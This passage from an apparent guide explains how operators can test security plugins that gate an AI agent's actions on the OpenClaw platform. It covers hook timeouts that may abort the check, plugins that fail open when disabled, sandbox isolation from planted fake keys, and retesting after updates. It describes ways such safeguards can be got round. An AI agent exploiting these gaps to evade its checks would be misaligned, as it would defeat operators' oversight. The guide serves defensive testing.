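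A slow server may have a different effect from an unreachable one. According to OpenClaw's *Plugin hooks*, an owner can set a time limit for a plugin's hook, after which OpenClaw aborts the hook and moves on. The description leaves it unclear whether a waiting tool call then runs. SafeMode normally waits 1.5 seconds for its server before blocking a call, so a shorter limit might abort the hook before it can block the call. The operator can test this by delaying the connection to the server.

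The operator should also disable the plugin and restart the Gateway. A plugin that hasn't loaded can't block a call or warn that it is missing, so the forbidden action may now succeed even if the vendor promises that the plugin blocks everything when it fails. The sandbox works separately, so once the operator has turned it back on, the agent's shell commands should be unable to reach the fake keys with the plugin disabled.

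### What a pass would show

If the add-on passes, the operator knows that it loads, receives the agent's actions, detects the planted examples and behaves as intended when its server fails. Without these checks, an add-on that only logs, or that never loaded, can leave an installation unprotected without an error message. But passing doesn't establish the add-on's detection rate, because a gate that blocked one command might miss the same action in different words, as Taneja and Weber's gate often did.

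A failure can be more conclusive. If the agent saves a note in the forbidden folder, the gate does not reliably enforce that rule on this installation, whatever its results elsewhere. The operator can correct the settings and repeat the test, or choose another product.

The operator should repeat the test after updating OpenClaw, the add-on or the model. Some add-ons also change without an update. Inherence can revise the rules on its server at any time, and the Watcher learns from the attacks it processes. In Liu and colleagues' own test, the Watcher's success rate rose from about 90 to 95 per cent over 100 cases, but this learning could also lead it to block legitimate actions. For products like these, a monthly test makes sense even if the version number stays the same.

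If the add-on does not improve the results, the operator should remove it, because it keeps its access to the agent's messages and commands while installed. Uninstalling a plugin may not reverse what its setup script did, so the operator should compare the device records, settings and instruction files with the saved copies again, and revoke any rights or keys the add-on no longer needs.
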